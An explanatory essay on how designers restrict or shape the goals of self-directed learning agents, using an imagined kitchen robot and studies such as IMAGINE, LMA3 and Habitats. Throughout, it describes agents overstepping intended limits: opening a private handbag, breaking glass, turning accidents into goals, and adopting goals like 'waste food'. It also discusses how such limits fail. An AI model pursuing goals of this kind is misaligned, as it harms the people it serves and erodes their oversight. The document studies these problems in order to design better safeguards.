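# Restricting and shaping the goals of agents that set their own goals

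## What is an agent that sets its own goals, and where can its goals be limited?

An autotelic agent is an artificial learning system that generates, selects and pursues its own goals and judges whether it has reached them. The word "autotelic" combines the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end). The online tutorial *Goal Exploration Processes* recounts that the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi introduced the term after studying painters, rock climbers and others who became absorbed in an activity without any outside reward. AI researchers later borrowed it, and they build such agents hoping that a machine that practises on its own will learn a broad range of skills, including some that nobody thought to ask for.

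In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) connected an ordinary AI coding assistant to a simulated body on a small island and gave it no task beyond general encouragement to be curious. Over thirty hours, thirteen copies built towers, drew patterns with cubes, bowled with a rock and kept notes on what worked. The researchers then tested them on four measurable goals, such as building the tallest tower in a fixed time, and they generally beat agents that had never been on the island. Some had found an effective technique that the simulator's designers did not know it allowed. Such discoveries can help make robots versatile, but they also make limits hard to design, because nobody can write a specific rule about an ability they do not know exists.

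### Policies, rewards and a robot in a kitchen

Researchers usually build autotelic agents with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score called the reward. A function called the policy picks the agent's next action based on its current situation, and the agent learns by adjusting the policy to increase the total reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer decides what earns reward.

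An intrinsic motivation is a reward that the agent computes for itself. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds: novelty, which rewards observations that differ from those in memory; surprise, which rewards wrong predictions about the world; and competence, which rewards getting better at reaching a goal. Only competence requires goals. A robot motivated by surprise alone is drawn to whatever it predicts badly, without setting a goal.

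A skill is a learned behaviour that the agent can reuse. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) uses the word more narrowly, for a goal together with the policy that reaches it. The wider sense is useful because an agent may also learn behaviours that don't correspond to any goal it has a name for.

A household robot with one arm and a camera is alone in a family kitchen for the afternoon. Potatoes, a knife, a mug and a wine glass stand on the counter. A handbag hangs from a chair, and a door leads to a study that the family keeps private. Nobody has given the robot a task. This scene is invented, but it resembles a real experiment. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent called LMA3 in a text-only simulated kitchen, where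 it could set itself goals such as slicing a yellow potato or putting the knife in the cutlery drawer.

### What a goal consists of

In their survey, Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, *g* = (*z*, *R*). Here *z* is a compact representation of the goal, usually a short list of numbers, and *R* is the achievement function, the rule that tells the agent whether or how far it has reached the goal. For "mug on the shelf", *z* might be the three coordinates of a spot on the shelf. The achievement function might be

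*R*(*s*) = 1 if *D*(*φ*(*s*), *z*) < *ε*, and 0 otherwise,

where *s* is the state of the kitchen, *φ* extracts the feature that matters (the mug's position), *D* measures distance and *ε* is a tolerance of, say, two centimetres. When the goal is a sentence such as "tidy the counter", no simple distance will do, and the achievement function becomes a classifier that looks at the situation and answers yes or no.

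A goal's representation and its achievement function both matter for control. The function above checks only the mug's position, so a cracked mug on the shelf scores 1, and so does an intact mug that knocked the wine glass to the floor on its way up. Two robots with the same representation of a goal may learn quite different things if their achievement functions differ.

The goal space is the set of all such pairs that an agent can represent and therefore set as goals. If the kitchen robot's goal space contains only positions of the mug, the robot cannot set itself the goal of opening the handbag, but it might still knock the handbag over while carrying the mug.

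Early systems that pursued many goals trained a separate policy for each one, so their designers had to know the number of goals in advance. Most current systems use a goal-conditioned policy, a single controller that takes both the state and the goal as inputs. Practice at one goal then improves performance at others, sometimes at goals the agent has never tried. This is efficient, but it means that a list of the goals an agent has practised doesn't cover everything it can do.

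### How it differs from an agent that follows instructions

An agent that follows instructions may have exactly the same goal-conditioned policy as an autotelic agent, but the autotelic agent chooses its own goals. When a person tells a robot to put a mug on the shelf, the person supplies the goal, and engineers typically supply the test for success as well.

This difference comes in degrees. Colas and colleagues count an agent as autotelic if it selects its own goals, even when engineers have fixed how it represents goals, which goals are valid and what counts as success. More advanced agents learn some or all of these for themselves. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scale for robots. Some robots find their own way to carry out an assigned task, and some also invent sub-goals along the way. Open-ended learners are at the top of the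 scale, and their only assignment is to learn as much as they can. The paper points out that designers cannot fully anticipate what such a robot will learn, even when it has an intended use.

Agents built on language models can take instructions into account without being bound by them. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) presents an agent that reads the user's request and then writes its own task, which may refine, change or replace the request.

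People want to limit these agents' goals for fairly ordinary reasons. Baldassarre and colleagues warn that a robot guided only by intrinsic motivations might search a personal bag, break fragile objects, enter a forbidden room, or spend its time on skills of no use to its owner. Much of this risk goes unnoticed in laboratory worlds, because they contain little to damage. On the simulated island, one of the agents threw its only ring too hard and lost it in the ocean, but the researchers' software restored every object at the start of the next hour, which can't happen in a real kitchen.

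### One cycle in the kitchen

The robot learns in a loop that begins with the goal generator, which proposes goals such as rolling a potato to the wall, opening the drawer, or putting the knife in the drawer. In LMA3, the goal generator is a language model. It receives a record of the agent's previous attempt and up to sixty goals the agent has already reached, and returns a new goal broken into two to four familiar steps.

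Next the goal selector chooses which goal to practise. A common criterion is learning progress, the recent change in the robot's success rate at a goal. This steers the robot away from goals it has mastered or cannot reach. One formula in the survey gives each goal the value (1 − *SR*) × *LP*, where *SR* is the success rate and *LP* is the size of the recent change. Suppose the robot opens the drawer 90% of the time and has recently improved by 2 percentage points, while it gets the knife into the drawer 30% of the time and has improved by 20. The drawer scores 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 and the knife scores 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14, seventy times as much. The formula doesn't take into account whether a goal is acceptable, so if the robot were improving fastest at balancing the wine glass on the edge of the counter, it would practise that.

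The robot's policy then takes the goal "knife in the drawer" and the camera image as input and moves the arm. The gripper closes, but the knife slips and lands on the floor. The achievement function compares the outcome with the goal and returns 0.

Most autotelic agents then treat the failure as a success at a different goal. The robot did not put the knife in the drawer, but it did put it on the floor, so it stores the episode a second time with "put the knife on the floor" as the goal. Finally, it adjusts its policy using both versions of the episode. A more advanced agent also updates its goal representations, achievement functions and selector, so the parts that a limit would depend on can change with experience. The island agents are a partial exception, because they learned by writing notes to themselves while the underlying model stayed the same.

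### Learning from the wrong outcome

Hindsight relabelling means storing an episode under a goal that the agent happened to reach. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the technique under the name in its title, using the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. An ordinary algorithm learns only that the shot failed. With relabelling, it can also learn that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

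The method needs a function *m* that takes any state and returns a goal which that state satisfies. After an episode ending in state *s*, the agent stores each step twice, once with the original goal and once with the goal *m*(*s*), and recomputes the reward for the new goal. This is valid because the goal affects what the agent does but not the physics. Given the same movements, the knife would have fallen the same way whatever the robot was trying to achieve.

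Relabelling helps most when success is rare. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested a row of *n* switches in which each action flips one switch and the agent scores −1 at every step until the row matches a target pattern. Forty switches have over a trillion possible patterns, so an agent flipping at random will almost never succeed. Their algorithm solved the problem for up to 13 switches without relabelling and up to 50 with it. Relabelling also made it possible to train a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects using only a signal of success or failure.

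It has since spread beyond such tasks. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to robot policies that take in images and language, relabelling their failures on a task they cannot yet solve. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) rewrites the failed runs of language-model agents. For example, an agent asked to find a supplier under a price cap may find one just above it. Its comparison of suppliers is still correct and can serve as a good answer to a slightly different request. Training on the rewritten failures raised success rates by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points over training on successes alone.

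Relabelling can turn an accident into a goal, even if no generator proposed that goal and no selector chose it. Suppose the robot's arm sweeps the wine glass off the counter. If the goal space includes the state of the glass, the robot can store the episode as a successful attempt at "glass in pieces on the floor", which may then become a goal. In LMA3, the language model that relabels episodes can describe anything the agent achieved, and the agent draws its goals from those descriptions for the 4,000 episodes that follow its first random attempt. Limiting the goal space would stop accidents from becoming goals in this way, since *m* can only return goals that the space contains, but limiting the goal selector alone would not. Designers could also write exceptions into the relabelling rule, which was fixed code in early systems. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* lists learning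 that rule automatically as a project for future work.

### Five places to put a limit

The cycle offers five points at which people can intervene.

Designers can limit what the agent is able to represent. One way is to fix the goal space in advance, so that the kitchen robot, for example, can represent only positions of the mug. Stating goals in natural language is a looser limit, because it allows any goal a sentence can describe but draws on categories that people already use.

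An agent's goals can be limited when it proposes them. A value filter, which compares each proposed goal with stated values or rules, would sit between the generator and the selector and reject goals such as "look inside the handbag". Relabelling also supplies goals, and a filter that checks only the generator's output would miss them. Language models influence proposals too, through their training and the examples in their prompts.

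Human feedback mostly affects goal selection, with people indicating which of the available goals the agent should practice more. A stated purpose can also affect selection by giving extra weight to goals that serve it. *From Language to Drives* (2026) adds a drive that makes the robot keep asking for clarification until it has a coherent understanding of what the person intends. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) proposes that teachers influence either how the agent represents goals or how it samples them.

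A designer can also control what counts as success. For example, the designer could rewrite the achievement function for "mug on the shelf" so that it returns 1 only if nothing else in the kitchen has broken. If the agent learns its achievement functions from people's descriptions, those people help set the standard for success, whether or not they realize it.

The last place to set a limit is the set of actions the agent may use to pursue a goal. In one of their tasks, Andrychowicz and colleagues locked the robot's fingers so that it could push a box but not grasp it. A lock on the study door and a cap on the arm's speed work similarly. These limits apply whatever goal the robot is pursuing, and they are the only one of the five kinds that directly restricts how it behaves while pursuing a permitted goal.

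### Restriction and shaping

Goals can be restricted or shaped at any of the points where they form. Restriction makes some goals impossible to represent, propose or adopt, while shaping makes some goals more likely than others without excluding any. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) uses shaping to bias a robot's exploration towards objects relevant to what the user wants. A kitchen robot built this way for a user interested in cooking would spend most of its time on objects such as potatoes, but it could still open a handbag.

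Whether shaping is enough depends on the harm. Suppose shaping reduces the chance of choosing a handbag goal to one in a thousand per cycle. A robot that completes 200 cycles a day will still go for the handbag about once every five days. That is tolerable if the only harm is wasted time, and shaping leaves room for useful goals nobody foresaw. It is not good enough if the goal involves a private bag or an irreplaceable glass. In those cases a restriction seems better, although it also rules out some harmless goals. In practice, the two forms overlap. A value filter is meant as a restriction, but if it wrongly passes one bad goal in a hundred, some will get through over thousands of proposals, so the filter only makes bad goals rarer, as shaping does.

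Shaping can also wear off. When Nachkov and colleagues told their agent to prefer more novel tasks, it adjusted its choices sensibly on the next run, but it had not saved the advice to its long-term memory, and the effect soon disappeared. Without guidance, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a palindrome checker and several programs for testing perfect numbers and square numbers, all common exercises in its language model's training text.

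## What does a goal space fixed by its designers rule out?

Designers can set a lasting limit on an agent's goals by fixing the goal space before learning starts, so that neither the goal generator nor hindsight relabelling can add to it. How much harm the limit still allows depends on how they define the space.

### Lists and features

The simplest fixed space is a list. The kitchen robot's designers might write down thirty goals, from "mug on the shelf" to "drawer open", and program an achievement function for each. Anyone can read the list in a few minutes and remove the goals they dislike. The robot still chooses what to practise and when, but it will never set itself a goal that isn't on the list. That suits a robot with a known job, but it defeats most of the purpose of building an agent meant to surprise people with what it learns.

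Designers can instead choose the features in which the agent may vary its behaviour. If the feature is the mug's position, every point within the arm's reach is a possible goal, and a few lines of code define all of them. Researchers use the same idea in unsupervised skill discovery, in which an agent builds up a collection of skills without any task reward. Each skill has a code, *z*, and a second program called the discriminator tries to guess the code from what changed in the world. The agent's reward is

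*r* = log *q*(*z* | *s*, *s*′),

where *q* is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct code after seeing the change from state *s* to state *s*′. With four skills that look alike, the discriminator can only guess, and the reward is log 0.25, or about −1.39. If the skills differ so clearly that it is 90% sure, the reward rises to about −0.11. A discriminator that sees only the mug's position therefore gives the agent no reason to learn skills that differ in any other way.

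An agent may still do unwelcome things while pursuing a goal within the fixed space. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023), in *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, discuss an earlier attempt by Eysenbach and colleagues to choose by hand the features in which an agent's skills should vary. They object that the agent can learn undesirable skills that vary in the chosen feature. In their example, a cooking robot can vary a knife's position by moving it towards a chopping board or towards a person.

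In *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023) had a simulated two-armed robot discover ways of handling a box on a table. Their discriminator received only twelve numbers describing the box's position and orientation. This limited the variety of skills to differences in the box's pose, but it did not restrict how the arms produced those differences. Without any further limit, the robot learned skills that pressed too hard and kept pushing the box out of its reach.

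### A grammar of goals

A formal goal language gives the agent a vocabulary and rules for combining its terms. The vocabulary is mainly predicates, relations that a computer can test, such as "the mug is on the shelf" or "the robot is holding the knife". The agent can write any goal that the rules permit, including many that the designers never considered.

Suppose the kitchen robot's goals follow the template verb, object, place, with five verbs, ten objects and four places. That gives 5 × 10 × 4 = 200 goals, including useless ones such as wiping a potato on the shelf. There are 200² = 40,000 goals with two ordered steps and 200³ = 8 million with three. If the family asks the designers to remove "handbag" from the list of objects, 5 × 9 × 4 = 180 single-step goals remain, along with 32,400 two-step goals and about 5.8 million three-step goals. Deleting one word is an efficient restriction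 because it rules out every goal that mentions a handbag, including more than two million three-step goals, without anyone having to read them.

A fixed goal space doesn't prevent harm that comes from combining permitted goals. "Turn the knob on the stove" alone heats an empty ring, and "put the dishcloth on the stove" alone leaves a cloth on cold metal, but doing them in that order can start a fire. This pair is among the 32,400 that remain. At one minute per pair, a person would need 540 hours to check them all, and checking the triples would take about eleven years of working nonstop. Forbidding multi-step goals wouldn't help either, because the robot could choose the two single goals one after the other while the stove was still hot. Removing the stove knob from the goal space would work, but the robot could then no longer cook.

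Researchers have built much richer languages than this template. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) based theirs on goals that people invented. They asked each participant to make up a single-player game with a score in a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture, then translated 98 of the games by hand into short programs. Each program takes a recording of someone's behaviour and returns a number, so it serves as an achievement function. For example, a program represents a throw into a bin as a moment when the player holds the ball, then a stretch when the ball is moving and nobody holds it, then a moment when it lies in the bin.

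Because the language covers time, it can put conditions on how a player reaches a goal, which a target position cannot do. In one participant's game, the player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. A program for that game needs a predicate for "broken", and another program could use the same predicate to award a point for every broken object. Any language that can express a prohibition can also express its violation as a goal. If designers delete the predicate for "broken", an agent cannot make breakage a goal, but the designers also cannot write "without breaking anything" into the goals they do allow.

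Formal languages also rule out goals that nobody knows how to write as a test. Davidson and colleagues give the example of wanting to do well in school. Being considerate, one of the things a family would most like from a robot, has the same problem. This is one reason to state goals in ordinary language instead.

### Staying close to goals that people invent

The bedroom grammar permits a good deal that its human authors would not have bothered with. Participants threw balls and stacked blocks. Nobody tried to stack balls, and hardly anyone proposed throwing the laptop or a chair. The grammar allows goals that are physically improbable or even impossible, so the good sense in the original 98 games came from the people who invented them. Davidson and colleagues tried to capture some of it in a learned score, which they call a fitness function:

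*f*(*g*) = *θ* · *φ*(*g*).

Here *φ*(*g*) lists 89 properties of a game *g*, each scaled between 0 and 1, and *θ* holds a weight for each property. The properties include the size of the program, whether any of its conditions are redundant, and whether people in the study ever brought about the situations it mentions. To learn the weights, the researchers made 1,024 damaged versions of every human game by replacing a random piece of the program with one generated at random from the grammar. They then adjusted *θ* until the originals tended to outscore the damaged versions.

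A search procedure used this score to produce new games. It kept an archive of 2,000 cells, each for a different mix of elements such as throwing, stacking and sorting. At each step it altered a stored game at random and kept the result if its cell was empty or held a lower-scoring game. The 98 human games fall into 47 of the cells, which leaves 1,953 kinds of game that no participant had invented.

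A hundred new participants then rated games without knowing where they came from. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, appear in the preprint of the study, *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024):

| Rating | Games by people | Generated games from cells with a human example | Generated games from cells without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
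| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |

Raters showed no statistically significant preference between the human games and the generated games from the same cells. They rated the games from unfamiliar cells as less human-like and harder to understand. In one of those, the player had to throw golf balls into a bin but lost four points for each ball that landed there. The generated games from familiar cells differed from their human counterparts. In the median pair, only 18% of the relevant recorded behaviour satisfied parts of both games.

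The standard for comparison was fairly low, since raters agreed poorly with one another and scored even the human games below the midpoint for human-likeness. The researchers also left out the ten generated games with the lowest fitness scores from unfamiliar cells, so the real drop in those cells may be steeper than the one in the table.

A designer could use this result to put a softer limit inside a hard one, by fixing the grammar and then having the agent draw goals only from cells where people have left examples. That would keep its goals recognisable but not necessarily acceptable, because the fitness function measures only resemblance to the collected games. If participants had created games about smashing crockery, similar games would have scored well. The softer limit would also reduce originality, as games with higher fitness scores tended to get lower ratings for creativity.

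### Writing down what is unsafe

Since permitted goals can lead to harm, some designers write their limits as a list of forbidden states of the world. In the kitchen, the list might include "no cloth on a hot ring", which covers the dishcloth however the robot came to put it there. Kim and colleagues, who set out the problem in a 2022 workshop paper, *Safety-Guaranteed Skill Discovery for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, took this approach with their two-armed robot. They classed five kinds of state as unsafe: a joint beyond 95% of its physical limit, a joint turning faster than 10 radians per second, a contact force on the robot of 100 newtons or more, a hand moving faster than 2 metres per second, and the box outside the robot's reach.

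A check that reacts only once the robot is in one of these states comes too late, because a fast-moving arm cannot stop at once. The method therefore uses a safety critic, a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to an unsafe state later on. Kim and colleagues took it from *Learning to be Safe* (2020), which trained a critic in practice environments and then used it to constrain a policy learning a new task. Let *I*(*s*) be 1 if state *s* is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The critic obeys

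*Q*safe(*s*, *a*) = *I*(*s*) + (1 − *I*(*s*)) × *γ* × E[*Q*safe(*s*′, *a*′)],

where *a* is the action, *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action, E is the average over what might happen, and *γ* is a number a little below 1 that makes distant dangers count for less. Take *γ* = 0.9 and suppose the box is certain to slide out of reach in two steps. The critic's value is 1 when that happens, 0.9 one step earlier and 0.81 two steps earlier. If the chance of losing the box is only one in ten, the value two steps earlier is 0.081.

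During training, the policy maximises

*Q*skill − *λ*(*Q*safe − *ε*),

in which *Q*skill is the expected reward for distinctive skills, *ε* is the risk the designers will tolerate, and *λ* is a penalty weight. The weight grows while the estimated risk is above *ε* and shrinks while it is below. A skill that is varied but dangerous becomes steadily less worthwhile.

Kim and colleagues trained the robot on random sequences of three skills, so the critic could also penalise combinations that are dangerous only in sequence. This partly addresses the problem of the stove and the dishcloth. The share of episodes without a violation hardly changed when they varied how long each skill ran. When they let the sequences run longer than in training, it fell gradually but stayed above 90%. They also had the robot use the skills in three later tasks that involved moving or turning the box. With skills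 learned without the constraint, almost every episode contained a violation. The constrained skills were far safer, and the robot learned the tasks faster with them, possibly, the researchers suggest, because it had fewer actions to search through.

These results all come from simulation, and a rate above 90% could still mean a violation in nearly one episode out of ten. The method turns the five rules into a penalty with a tolerance, so in practice they make unsafe behaviour rare, as strong shaping does, instead of ruling it out as a restriction would. A sensible rule can also exclude a useful ability. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the rule about keeping the box within reach makes no sense for a robot learning to throw.

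*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) applies hand-written safety limits to physical robots, which discover skills in the real world without anyone defining the range of skills beforehand. The user supplies only a cost function, which is zero or negative in a hand-defined set of safe states and positive in all others. Every skill must keep its expected total cost, discounted over time, at or below zero. Falling over is the standard example of an unsafe state. If safe states have negative costs, a long safe stretch can offset the cost of a brief fall. Setting the cost of safe states to exactly zero prevents this, so every fall counts.

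Rules about states, like lists of goals, cover only what someone thought to include. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025) argue in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* that predefined constraints are limited by what the user knows and cannot adapt to dangers that the agent discovers first. For example, a robot that gently nudged a wine glass off the counter while moving the box would break none of the five rules above. Hussonnois and colleagues instead propose learning the limits from human feedback during training, so the boundary is not complete when training begins.

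### When a language model writes the goals

The systems described so far either search a grammar or learn skills directly. In *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), language models write the goals as ordinary Python programs. The designers fix the interface. Every goal must be a function that takes the state before an action, the action, the state after it and some extra information about the environment, and returns a numerical reward.

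The system keeps a population of pairs, each with a reward program and a policy trained on it. In every generation it scores every policy under every reward. A pair survives only if its policy is the best in the population at its own reward and also does better than random actions. Suppose a policy trained to lay out three cards in ascending order scores 60 on that goal, and a policy trained on a harder arithmetic pattern scores 75 on it. The ascending-order pair then drops out, but the population can still sort cards even though it no longer contains that goal, which matters to anyone hoping to control such a system. In one run, a policy trained on an arithmetic goal similarly displaced the policies trained on several simpler patterns.

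A language model called the Planner then receives the survivors, the table of scores, and summary measures of skill and diversity. It sets the number of new goals, selects up to three parents for each and writes a short instruction. A separately prompted model, the Mutator, turns the instruction into code. Bolouri and colleagues ran the system in four simulated environments (a card table, a pole balanced on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a running body called Cheetah), with three random seeds each. They compared it with a version that had no Planner and another that wrote every reward from scratch. Averaged over the environments, the final population's diversity was about 1.8 times that of the version without a Planner and 2.5 times that of the from-scratch version.

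Diversity here means how differently the policies score across the population's own rewards. Each method wrote its own rewards, so the three figures aren't directly comparable. A separate test on ten card tasks, which the researchers had fixed beforehand, is more convincing. For each method, they trained a controller to switch between fifteen finished policies, then compared it with policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes, counting a tie as half a win. After 10,000 practice episodes, the controller using Habitats policies scored 62%, with ties on five of the ten tasks. The other two methods scored 53% and 47%. These figures don't account for the resources used to evolve the policies.

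The fixed interface rules out less than it seems to. The states that Cheetah's reward programs receive leave out the body's horizontal position, so a program cannot directly check whether Cheetah has reached a certain spot. But the states do include horizontal speed, and reward programs may keep a running memory during an episode, so a program can work out how far Cheetah has travelled by adding up the speed. The interface also offers a call that gives access to the underlying physics simulator. Designers who remove a variable to exclude a goal need to check whether the agent can reconstruct it from the remaining variables.

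Nothing in the system tests whether a goal is desirable. Before training, software checks each new program's syntax and test-runs it in a sandbox, and the Mutator gets up to three more attempts if the program fails. The survival rule then checks that a policy can learn the goal. One goal that passed, the "Downward Stroller", rewards the cart for moving with its pole hanging straight down, which standard versions of the task treat as failure. That is harmless and rather ingenious in a simulator, but in the kitchen, a program that gave one point for every piece of glass on the floor would also be valid Python and easy to learn. The Mutator is instructed to write simple, interpretable rewards with comments explaining the intended behaviour, so a person could spot such a program by reading it, but no step in the process requires anyone to do so.

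Bolouri and colleagues warn that outside controlled simulations the method could produce unintended goals, exploit flaws in the evaluation or weaken human oversight. For real-world use, they would require a sandbox, limited permissions, an independent evaluation, a person's approval before deployment, and a dependable way to stop the system and undo its changes. Most of these safeguards limit what the agent can do or let people step in, but don't change the goal space.

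### The stepping-stone objection

Fixing the goal space may also prevent the agent from learning to do what its designers want. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley made the best-known version of this argument in their work on novelty search, an evolutionary method that rewards behaviour for differing from earlier behaviour and ignores how close it comes to an objective. In a maze, a robot rewarded for getting closer to the exit may get stuck in a nearby dead end because the correct route first leads away from the exit. Useful stepping stones often look nothing like the final achievement, so a designer who admits only sensible-looking goals will probably exclude some of them.

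One family of goals in Habitats fits the argument. In the cart and pole environment, the system produced a reward for spinning the pole as fast as possible, with a smooth term for keeping the cart near the middle of the track. A later program descended from this one kept the centring term but replaced the spinning with holding the pole upright and still. A designer who allowed only balancing goals would have excluded the earlier spinning reward. This is weak evidence that the spinning reward was necessary, though, since an engineer could have written the balancing reward directly.

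The usual reply is that a bounded space can still be enormous. The bedroom grammar is fixed but contains infinitely many programs. The card table in Habitats has a hand and three slots, each either empty or holding a card from 1 to 8, which makes 9⁴ = 6,561 states. If any set of those states can count as success, there are 2⁶⁵⁶¹ possible goals, a number nearly two thousand digits long. The system did not come close to exhausting them. When Bolouri and colleagues switched to a stronger language model and kept the interface the same, final diversity at the card table rose by 62% over the default model.

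But even an infinite goal space can lack the right stepping stone, just as the infinitely many even numbers don't include 7. A grammar with no predicate for temperature, and no way to work temperature out from its other terms, contains no goals about heat, however many programs it permits. The reply therefore holds only when the agent can build the missing step from the vocabulary it has. Some exclusions do no harm. Kim and colleagues' robot, for example, learned its later tasks faster with the unsafe states ruled out.

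A very large goal space is also hard to inspect. The kitchen robot's owners could read a list of thirty goals before switching it on. If a grammar or programming language defines the goals instead, the owners can know which objects and measurements a goal may refer to, but they will have seen almost none of the goals.

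## Does stating goals in natural language keep them within familiar bounds?

Cédric Colas, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Olivier Sigaud and their collaborators want autotelic agents to express their goals in ordinary language, partly because most families could read "put the knife in the drawer" but could not check a reward program. The researchers also expect language to influence which goals an agent forms.

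Part of that influence comes from the words themselves, because an agent whose goals are sentences will mostly distinguish the situations that people bother to distinguish. A camera can register thousands of slightly different arrangements of a kitchen, so an agent looking for novelty could keep finding it by moving a mug a millimetre at a time. English has no everyday names for most of those arrangements, but it has words for full and empty cups, clean and dirty plates, and open and closed doors.

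Language may also pass on norms. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022), in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that children turn conversations with adults into inner speech that they use to guide themselves. They argue that an agent immersed in human language would likewise pick up people's values, customs and interests, and suggest using large language models as imperfect models of a culture. They warn that such models repeat falsehoods and harmful biases, and that culture can hold back good ideas, as when belief in an Earth-centred universe delayed acceptance of the Sun-centred one.

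This argument supports shaping goals but gives little support to restricting them. English has words for the things its speakers condemn, including theft, arson and reading other people's letters. Any norms in a text lie in how people use those words, and that usage can make a goal less likely but not impossible to state.

### IMAGINE and the partner's missing sentences

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduces IMAGINE, an agent that starts with no goals and no knowledge of language. It controls a hand in a flat simulated world, where each scene contains three objects. The 32 types of object are ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, food and water. The hand can move, grasp objects and make some of them grow. Animals grow if the hand brings them food or water, plants grow only if it brings them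 water, and furniture never grows.

A social partner, here a simple program standing in for a parent, watches the agent and describes the outcome of each episode in sentences such as "You grasp red cat". The agent drops the "you" and adds "grasp red cat" to its list of goals.

The agent uses the same sentences to train its achievement function, a neural network that judges whether a scene satisfies a sentence. It pairs the final scene with every sentence the partner used and labels those pairs as successes, then pairs the scene with every other sentence it knows and labels those as failures. The failure labels are reliable only because this partner never leaves out a true description from its repertoire. With the trained network, the agent can practise without external reward.

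After a few thousand episodes, the agent starts inventing goals by swapping words. If two known sentences differ by a single word, it treats the two words as interchangeable. For example, if it knows "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". From then on it picks invented goals about half the time.

To test this, the researchers held back 64 of the world's 256 achievable goals, which the partner never mentioned. Agents that invented goals succeeded at these 76% of the time on average, compared with 51% for those that did not. The partner had described growing animals, for example, but never growing plants. At first the agents brought plants food and water equally often, as they would for an animal. Once they began to practise growing plants, their learned achievement function rewarded them mainly when they had brought water, so they began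 to bring water more often.

Sigaud and colleagues count the ability to form goals that a tutor never mentioned among the benefits of language, but it is a problem for anyone hoping to keep an agent within the goals that people have described. The partner's silence about plants was part of an experiment, but a real parent may leave something out because it never came up or because they would rather the agent didn't do it. Word-swapping doesn't distinguish between these two reasons. If the family tells the kitchen robot "you lifted the jar", "you opened the jar" and, after it clears the floor, "you lifted the handbag", IMAGINE's rule makes "open the handbag" a goal.

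The agent also invented goals that no one could achieve. The supplement to *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* lists all 136 new sentences that the method can produce from the partner's descriptions. Of these, 56 are among the held-back goals. The other 80 are either ungrammatical, such as "go left right", or impossible in that world, such as "grow red lamp". Agents carried food and water to the furniture, which the researchers liken to a child trying to feed a doll. They suggest training several achievement functions and dropping any goal on which their outputs differ. That might remove "grow red lamp", but probably not "open the handbag", because its meaning is clear.

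The partner's vocabulary did limit the agent in one way. The partner never used the word "flower", so the agent could not invent any of the eight held-back goals that contained it. But leaving out a word restricts the agent only partly, because the partner also used the phrase "grasp any red thing", and grasping a red flower satisfies that goal.

People may need to be present only briefly to have this influence. When the partner described outcomes only during the first tenth of training, agents that invented goals still did better on the held-back goals than agents that had the partner throughout but invented nothing. This makes the method practical for a busy family, but it also means that agents may practise most of their invented goals with nobody there to comment on them.

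### LMA3 and nine thousand kitchen goals

IMAGINE's language had three verbs, whereas LMA3, the agent in the text-only kitchen, could use any sentence its language model, an early version of ChatGPT, could write. As relabeller, the model read the record of each episode, which lasted up to 25 actions, and described up to ten goals the agent had reached. As goal generator, it proposed new goals made of familiar steps. As judge, it decided whether the agent had achieved its goals and checked the relabeller's descriptions.

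Colas and colleagues report that LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions in 10,000 episodes, while a comparison agent had 69 hand-written goals. LMA3 was never given the list of 69, but when the researchers searched its stored action sequences with a reliable test for each goal, they found sequences that achieved about 98% of them. This is good evidence that a language model can lead an agent to things people care about in a kitchen.

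The collection also included "wield the knife", "pack potatoes and apples in the dishwasher" and "waste food". "Waste food" is a human idea, but a hand-written list of cooking tasks would probably not include it. Nothing in the system rejected these goals, because the relabeller's instructions called for the "most interesting, impressive, novel or creative goals" and set no standard of acceptability. The goal generator was much more conventional. Nearly everything it proposed was some kind of recipe, which the researchers attributed to the narrow world of ingredients and appliances.

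A small change to the relabeller's prompt had a large effect on the goals the agent collected. The prompt contained eleven sample descriptions. When the researchers replaced simple ones, such as "roast a white onion", with more elaborate ones, such as "find out whether the keyholder has something on it", the agent collected a more varied set of goals, and more of them combined several actions. A family could use the same method to encourage careful or considerate goals, but examples cannot rule out any goal.

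### What language models choose when nobody assigns a task

More recent agents let a language model run the whole cycle, so the model's own preferences matter more. Nachkov and colleagues, whose agent wrote calculators and password generators, found that its choices depended heavily on the prompt. It explored the surrounding files only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones. It also proposed the same tasks again because it failed to record that it had finished them. Asking it to save each task with its actions and outcome produced the greatest variety. The model was small by 2025 standards, and some of these faults look like ordinary memory problems.

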